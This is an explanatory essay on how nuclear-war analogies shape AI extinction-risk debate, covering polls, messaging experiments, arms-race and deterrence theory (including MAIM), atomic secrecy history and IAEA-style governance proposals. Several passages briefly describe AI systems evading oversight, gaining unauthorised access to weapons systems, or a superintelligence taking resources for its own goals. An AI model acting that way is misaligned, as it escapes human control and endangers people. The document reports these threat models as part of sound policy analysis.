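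The Associated Press began its account of AI doomsday scenarios with familiar dangers. Its article, which ABC News published as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), covers nuclear war first, then engineered disease, and then misalignment, the possibility that AI systems act without human authorisation or evade oversight. In the version on the site of WGAU, a radio station in Georgia, also titled *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the first two parts are headed "Nuclear winter" and "Bioweapons".

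The reporters cited a 2025 RAND study, which found that strict safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. That might change if armed forces made AI part of the decision or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, humans still oversaw and carried out the attack. The reporters concluded that many researchers see the main danger as people, nations or groups using AI against their enemies.

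Comparisons with bombs and germs therefore explain misuse well, but they help much less with loss of control, because readers picture a missile or a virus as something that somebody launches or releases. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians about a different danger, a superintelligent system that takes the resources people need to survive and uses them for its own goals. The article's other example, the machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, is closer to this, but it is also the example readers are most likely to find silly.

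The article also gets nuclear winter slightly wrong, attributing it to lingering radioactive fallout rather than to soot. The error doesn't affect a reader's understanding of AI, but it suggests that the article used "nuclear winter" mainly as shorthand for the end of the world.

### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters have used the CAIS sentence as a survey question, and have also asked people to rank AI against other dangers. Rethink Priorities did both and summarised the results in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two later polls that reused the sentence word for word. The most recent figures on extinction and political priorities come from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published by the magazine *The Argument*.

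| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | The most likely cause of human extinction | Nuclear war 42%, pandemic 8%, AI 4% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Agreement with the CAIS sentence | Agree 59%, disagree 26%, neutral 12% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Agreement with the CAIS sentence | Agree 70% |
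| Harvard Undergraduate Association | 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | Agreement with the CAIS sentence | Agree about 40% |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, pandemic 26%, asteroid 22%, AI 16% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction; top two political issues | Likely 27%; AI a top-two issue 6% |

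The first two rows show that, within a few weeks, 59 per cent of Americans agreed that extinction from AI should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and 4 per cent thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Someone who thought nuclear war was the most likely cause could still want something done about AI, so the results are consistent if most people took "alongside" to mean only that AI belongs somewhere on the list. They don't fit the headline about AI being on the scale of nuclear war, at least in terms of likelihood.

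Agreeing with the statement didn't mean people worried much, either. In the same June poll, 68 per cent said they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life "only a little bit" at most. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15 per cent. Some very high answers raised the mean to 26 per cent, but the most common answer was around 1 per cent. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not fully understand what such numbers imply, and that agreeing with the statement does not mean supporting any particular policy.

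It would be wrong to conclude from the table that fear of AI quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. YouGov let people choose up to three dangers, which raises nearly every figure, and the share for pandemics more than tripled as well. AI did gain some ground on nuclear war, from about a tenth of its share to nearly three tenths, though some of that could also come from the change of format. (YouGov's list also included a zombie apocalypse, which 3 per cent chose.)

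Adults under 30 were the most likely to choose AI in the 2025 YouGov poll, at 21 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Yet two years earlier, the 18 to 24 age group had disagreed with the CAIS statement more than any other. Climate change may be part of the explanation, since 49 per cent of the under-30s chose it in the YouGov poll, compared with 26 per cent of the oldest group. Young people may worry about AI more than older people do and still resent seeing it promoted above climate change, which worries them most.

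Rethink Priorities looked into this disagreement by asking another 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorting the replies of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason was other priorities, mentioned by 36 per cent, and climate change came up particularly often. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43 per cent mentioned other priorities, compared with 28 per cent of the older half. Of all those who disagreed, 23 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought it wasn't a threat yet. (The press release gives 7.9 per cent for this last group, but in the full report that is the share who combined "not yet" with other priorities.) Smaller groups trusted that people would stay in control of AI, or stressed its benefits.

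Many people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", wrote one. Rethink Priorities took this as a warning that comparisons might provoke a backlash, but was cautious about how much it had shown. A person can reject the claim that AI is as bad as nuclear war and still support action on AI. People are also not very good at reporting why they hold a view. Only about 123 of the 1,101 respondents, or one in nine, both disagreed and cited other priorities.

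By 2026 many Americans were worried about AI, but few considered it a top political issue. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, as reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents can say they are concerned about AI without giving up any other issue, but if they can choose only two top issues, picking AI means leaving out the cost of living or health care. In Jain's poll three months earlier, 25 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, and only about 2 per cent both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. Since 6 per cent of all voters put AI in their top two, about two thirds of that group did not think it was likely to cause extinction and must have had another concern, perhaps jobs.

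### What the experiments varied

In all the polls on the CAIS sentence, every respondent read the same words, so nobody can tell how many would have agreed if the sentence had stopped after "global priority". Finding that out takes an experiment in which only some people see the comparison.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, came closest to testing what the statement's critics claimed in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate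 harms, which worried them much more in every case. The experiments did not compare a warning that mentions nuclear war with the same warning without it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time. Messages about jobs scored best on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Weapons of mass destruction, a separate theme, ranked in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

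This method ranks messages against each other, so a low score means that people found a message less compelling than the others, not that it put them off. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left a user doubting what was real, scored badly enough to pull down its theme's average. Still, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, so one poorly worded message is unlikely to explain its low ranking. The gap between the two catastrophic themes also suggests that people respond better to warnings that AI could lead to a familiar weapon than to warnings about extinction as such. But the two sets of messages differed in subject, so the gap can't be attributed to comparing AI with another threat.

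Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation for why nuclear war might engage the public where AI does not. People avoid reminders of death and engage most with dangers they can relate to their own lives. When the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on America in 1983, the audience knew pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has a comparable memory of AI. If this is right, campaigners who mention nuclear war are trying to draw on that memory, but no experiment has yet shown whether this works. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these psychological mechanisms in the case of AI.

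They also looked at Google searches. Interest in "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when CAIS published its statement, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. The statement did attract attention for a while, but it is unclear whether this was because of its wording or its remarkable signatories.

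Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked an audience whether they agreed with the CAIS sentence before and after a talk by Soares in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both times, agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent. Soares was promoting the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience had chosen to come, so agreement started high and had little room to rise. They had no comparison group that skipped the talk. The wording was the same both times, so the change reflects an hour of argument and discussion rather than the mention of pandemics and nuclear war.

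None of these studies isolates the effect of the comparison, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Rethink Priorities suggested such an experiment in 2023, and it would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the CAIS sentence, the same sentence without the comparison (its last ten words), or a version that adds climate change, and then ask about agreement, worry and support for particular policies. With agreement at around 60 per cent, about 1,500 people per version would be enough to detect a five-point difference four times out of five. Until someone runs it, campaigners who think the comparison makes AI risk seem more serious and critics who think it backfires are both relying on intuition.

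### Does the comparison distract people or serve the companies?

Critics responded to the statement within days. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from what they are doing, including data theft, heavy energy use and spreading bias. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. An editorial in *Nature* that year said that doomsday talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation, and encourages countries to race to develop AI.

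Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this out as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* so that they could check its steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

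They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did soar, to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the year before. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this, and it probably increased the talk of extinction as well. More money for AI could also pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they point out that executives were only some of the people who signed the CAIS statement, alongside academics, politicians and others without the same financial interest. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so he isn't a neutral referee, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.)

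Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against one version of the objection, that extinction stories make ordinary people care less about bias or disinformation. With 10,800 participants, the experiments should have detected such an effect. But the critics were also worried about institutions. A newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited days for debate, so a new subject can crowd out an old one even if every reader cares about both. Surveying individuals who have just read some headlines can't detect that, so somebody would have to study what editors and legislators dropped.

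A better objection concerns the comparison itself. Readers who take pandemics and nuclear war as typical might judge how serious a risk is by how many people it could kill, and conclude that biased software, stolen data and lost jobs are less serious. CAIS partly anticipated this objection. In its press release, it called addressing the harms people already suffer from AI crucial, and Hendrycks named misinformation among the immediate risks. The widely quoted statement leaves this out because it was kept to 22 words.

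People who suspect that the warning serves the companies give several reasons. Comparing a product with the atomic bomb makes it sound powerful, which may impress investors. Strict rules can also protect large firms from small competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was calling for government licences at the time. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told the Associated Press in 2026 that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and were tempting to the companies because they helped recruit certain kinds of people.

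Some facts fit this theory badly. Executives at Meta did not sign, though Meta also had investors to impress. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist in 2023, has since made the opposite comparison, calling doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Meta gave away its models at the time and licences might have hurt it, so the theory could still explain its position. Hinton had just left Google, saying he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers. Krueger now wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, and told the Canadian parliamentarians that one simple way would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which would ruin the companies' plans.

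A company's motives affect how much weight its signature deserves, though not whether its warning is true. The critics have a point about the signatures. The executives gave up very little by signing, because the sentence included no remedy and no specific obligations for them. As Roose noted, many of the signatories were racing to build the technology faster than their competitors, and the 22-word statement didn't require them to slow down.

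## Nuclear ideas about rivalry and secrecy

A company that slows down to make its AI safer may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that restrains its own companies may lose to a rival government. Cold War strategists spent decades on a similar problem. People who write about AI have borrowed three of their ideas: the arms race, deterrence by mutual destruction, and the secret state project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

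### The arms race

Arms races often grow out of what political scientists call the security dilemma. One state builds missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the missiles are only for defence and builds some too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and in more danger, even if neither wanted to attack.

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs. In this table, a higher number means a better outcome, and State A's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative.

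| State A | State B | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Arms | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Holds back | Arms | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Arms | Arms | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in the reward for arming alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by arming whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 1 instead of 0 if B arms). B reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. In the trust dilemma, A would rather hold back as long as B does, and arms only if it fears that B will. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

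The table applies to AI if "arms" is read as "races to build superintelligence". According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, have argued that this race is a trust dilemma. Racing makes a great-power war and loss of control more likely, so even a selfish state does best if everyone holds back. But this argument applies only to governments that take loss of control seriously. A government that expects its engineers to keep control of a superintelligence will see winning alone as the best outcome, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma.

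Matthijs Maas, one of the three researchers behind the idea of boring apocalypses, objected in 2019 that AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon system. Hospitals and factories can use it as well as armies, so a state that gave up AI would lose medical and economic benefits that a state giving up missiles would not. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that scholars tend to agree with Maas but accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. The table therefore suits autonomous weapons, or a superintelligence that would let its owner dominate everyone else, much better than it suits the market for chatbots. The table also has only two players, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by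 people who dismissed safety concerns.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) added features of a patent race, such as uncertainty and a first-mover advantage, to a model of the security dilemma. States in the model decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. The state that is behind waits until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but it may deploy while still behind if they are bitter enemies and it is capable enough.

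Hatz also reports that, in the model, spending on safety can paradoxically raise the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. Suppose a new system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a government refuses to deploy it. Safety research then cuts the chance to 10 per cent and the government goes ahead. The system is safer, but the risk to the world has risen from zero to 10 per cent. If the government would have deployed the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk by two thirds. The value of safety research therefore depends on how eager states are to deploy, and rivalry makes them more eager.

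*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that knowing more about a rival can raise or lower the risk. States may compete harder if they discover they are evenly matched, and relax if they discover a wide gap.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some of this behaviour in real people, who played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Players chose it more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the pattern. Players in a simple game aren't governments, but the result supports the theorists' main claim that competition can make people take risks they fully understand.

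The arms-race idea exposed a real problem, but its vocabulary can also make that problem worse. In the trust dilemma, each state's choice depends on what it believes about the other, so a politician who announces that the other side is racing as fast as it can gives both sides a reason to race. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own, although the Soviets had decided against a large build-up.

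*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how people use the arms race to argue against AI safety rules. They reason that military superiority has often kept countries safe, so slowing down for safety checks would leave a country vulnerable. They overlook that an unchecked system might endanger the country that built it.

It is much harder to show that such talk has caused any racing. AI companies compete for customers and investors regardless of what anyone calls it. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) thinks the politics of existential AI risk is already shaping relations between states, and mentions a warning by China's state security minister that American AI seriously endangers Chinese infrastructure. But the minister could have reached that view from what AI systems can do to computer networks, without drawing on nuclear history.

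### Deterrence by mutual destruction

Mutual assured destruction depends on the second strike. If a state can still retaliate after a nuclear attack, its enemy has no good reason to attack it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. Let I be 10 and D be 1,000. If the attack has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 122. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. Missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, keep that chance low.

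In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate with a second strike. A state that waits is no safer, because its rival's AGI could still cause a global catastrophe. Fear of disaster therefore doesn't restrain states as it did in the Cold War. The model relies on a very strong assumption about what AGI would do. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists reasons to doubt that assumption, including that states can keep nuclear command systems off any network and that dozens of warheads might survive even a clever attempt to disable them all.

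In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, proposed a different kind of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argued that the world was already close to it. It works like this:

1. One state approaches an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors.
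2. Its rivals conclude that their survival is at stake. If the recursion succeeds, the leading state may be able to overcome their nuclear deterrents. If it goes wrong, nobody will control the result.
3. The rivals threaten to sabotage, or "maim", the project. They can start with covert sabotage and move up to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, in the end, attacks on other targets.
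4. The leading state can't easily hide or protect such large, hot buildings. It expects the project to fail and doesn't attempt the recursion.
5. Each side uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and the stand-off gradually becomes an agreement that both can verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction despite the similar name. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore doesn't require a second strike, or even proof of who carried out the sabotage.

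Critics first criticized the red lines, the acts that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that AI has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. David Abecassis, writing in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, adds that developers can hand research over to AI a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. He also thinks a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond.

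Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because an attack on the grid is something one state does to another at a particular moment, while a recursion would be a gradual change inside a company.

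The next objection is that rivals can't see enough of each other's AI work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss the signs of a real breakthrough, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack for no reason. Hendrycks, who edits the magazine, and Khoja accept that both dangers exist but say they come with any race to superintelligence. They propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see without the inspections. The proposal isn't entirely circular, since security at most AI companies is lax and spies could provide some initial information. But states are also most likely to make mistakes in that early period, when they have only spies' reports to go on.

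Sabotage might also fail to stop an AI project. Developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful in that case, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

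The most serious criticism concerns early strikes. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that states would attack too soon, on poor intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would be tempted to strike early anyway, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war. In their view, agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would at least give everyone some warning. They are probably right that MAIM didn't create the temptation, but they haven't shown that a declared policy of sabotage reduces it.

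MAIM also conflicts with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper calls for developers to protect the weights of their models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that terrorists and hostile states can't steal them. Yet Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch AI projects and disrupt them without using missiles. Security that lets in Chinese spies but keeps out everyone else would be very hard to engineer.

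Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, assuming the United States is ahead of China. China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70 per cent likely). If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). The chance that all three claims hold is about 25 per cent. The percentages are one analyst's judgement, but the breakdown is useful because it shows that MAIM can fail if China does too little or if the United States refuses to back down.

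Deterrence theory drew attention to the possibility that a state might go to war to avoid losing a technology race, which earlier writing on AI safety had mostly overlooked. There is very little evidence that the theory has made states more aggressive. In 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. The greater risk is in how governments might act if the theory persuades them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and they expect attitudes to shift towards accepting sabotage in response. If superintelligence would not bring dominance, states that had accepted this argument might fight over a mistaken belief.

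Even defensive uses of deterrence carry some of this risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which recommends that the United States deter attacks on its AI industry, warns that publicly naming AI facilities as strategic targets could show adversaries how valuable and vulnerable they are. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

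### What the atomic scientists tried to hide

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission made it practical. He saw that it might lead to a bomb and feared that Germany would build one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Katja Grace to study his case because people cited him as having foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) covers the same events as part of a longer history.

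Szilárd's first attempt was a secret patent on the chain reaction in 1934. Grace couldn't establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to alert the military, but found that it did neither. After the discovery of fission, he asked other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Grace concluded that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

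Szilárd had more success with graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. He persuaded Fermi to withhold a result showing that it worked well. The Germans measured graphite badly and turned to heavy water, a scarce material whose supply the Allies could sabotage. Ord thinks the secrecy probably contributed to this, but notes that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice. Grace similarly concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

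Her conclusions are about Szilárd and don't offer a rule for AI, but they suggest that a few scientists can foresee a danger well in advance, and that voluntary secrecy fails as soon as one capable group declines to take part. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI researchers could agree among themselves to keep dangerous discoveries secret.

Ord is more concerned with what governments failed to keep secret. In September 1941 the Soviets received a summary of Britain's research on the bomb, at about the same time as the American scientists it was meant for. Spies later told the Soviets about plutonium and gave them a detailed design of the implosion bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the intelligence came to 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

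Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. In 1945 the US government published an official report on the project, then removed from the second version a sentence about a technical problem with reactors. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

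Ord concludes from nuclear history that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of AI development. Some people had suggested building more powerful AI first and working on safety just before it reached general intelligence. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, Ord expects key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety research.

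Ord admits that this relies heavily on one unusually successful spy service, which could recruit communist sympathisers. German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little. But the conclusion holds even if AI companies guard their secrets well. Wildeford and Delaney put the United States and China only months apart in AI, so the leader might have little time to spare.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

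In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The original project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, nearly one in every thousand Americans, but cost only about as much as the country spent on the war in nine days. AI companies already buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a state project would mainly add central control, secrecy and a declared rival.

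The nuclear analogy needs the most care in its treatment of the declared rival. Many atomic scientists joined the Allied bomb effort because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Ord considers this reasonable given what they knew, since Germany had the industrial capacity and had started early. But Germany never came close to a working bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known this. Signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly, and spies passed on Allied work that sped up the Soviet programme considerably.

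An American project for AGI could alarm other countries in the same way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses why they might fear a United States that alone had very powerful AI. If the logic of MAIM is even roughly right, such a project would also be an obvious target for sabotage. Ord doesn't recommend copying the original. He points out that the world is not on the brink of total war and that AI is not a weapon, and he hopes the same arms-race dynamic can be avoided.

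A secret project would also make safety harder to check. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a reaction that spread through the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculations and correctly concluded that it couldn't happen. But wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work, and the scientists who did it had strong reasons to want the project to continue. Ord compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American scientists expected one ingredient of a hydrogen bomb to stay inert. It reacted, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

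Ord suggests that the wartime project could have asked one team to make the strongest case for stopping and another to repeat the analysis independently. A secret AI project could do both, but it would still be asking its own employees whether to go on. The evidence about a new AI system would also probably be much less conclusive than a physics calculation.

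## Nuclear institutions as models for governing AI

Secrecy could only delay the spread of the atomic bomb, so after 1945 governments looked for a more lasting solution. According to the magazine Cosmos, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting every country benefit from nuclear energy. Governments never agreed to eliminate the weapons, but over the next quarter of a century they created an inspection agency and a treaty. People worried about AI have since proposed versions of both.

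### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a committee for the US State Department in 1946, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions, because any national plant making bomb fuel would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the plan to the UN that June, but it failed.

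Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds several explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That suspicion is understandable, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the new authority was working.

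President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that Eisenhower wanted to prevent the spread of weapons but also to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks. She thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several of the people involved believed they couldn't prevent it.

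The agency's inspectors work much like auditors:

1. A country declares how much nuclear material it holds at each site, and records what arrives and what leaves.
2. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
3. The inspectors add the opening stock to the arrivals, then subtract the departures and the closing stock. Anything left over is "material unaccounted for".
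4. They compare the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure only 101 kg, the missing 9 kg would be enough for a bomb.

This method has limits even for plutonium. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if none was stolen. Inspectors also can't audit a site they don't know about. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq, which had a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. They add that the agency uncovered several other violations and helped to reverse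 most of them, though not North Korea's.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made inspection part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while 32 operate nuclear power plants. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers agreed to the treaty only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look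 like.

### What people have proposed for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology. That month he and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models.

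OpenAI published this proposal eight days before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the statement can't have prompted it. But both drew on the comparison with nuclear weapons, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported an agency of this kind too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as an example. The comparison clearly influenced what people proposed, but it has had much less effect on governments, which haven't created an agency with such powers. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute is far more critical of the IAEA's record than Afina and Lewis are.

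Other proposals copy the NPT's bargain. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's speech. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. The American think tank CNAS (2024) likewise presented the NPT and the IAEA as a template for spreading the benefits of a technology while controlling its raw materials. Its director of studies, Paul Scharre, told CyberScoop that governments could track advanced chips, license the data centres used for training and monitor who trains very capable models. Countries that accepted these rules would get easier access to the models for peaceful work, such as scientific research.

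Access to an AI model over the internet is a weaker part of the bargain than a nuclear reactor, because the supplier can switch it off and leave the country with nothing. A country that buys a reactor has it on its own soil, though it may still depend on others for fuel. Critics have long complained that the nuclear treaty divides the world into two classes of country, and Hatz notes that a club of chip-rich states would risk doing the same.

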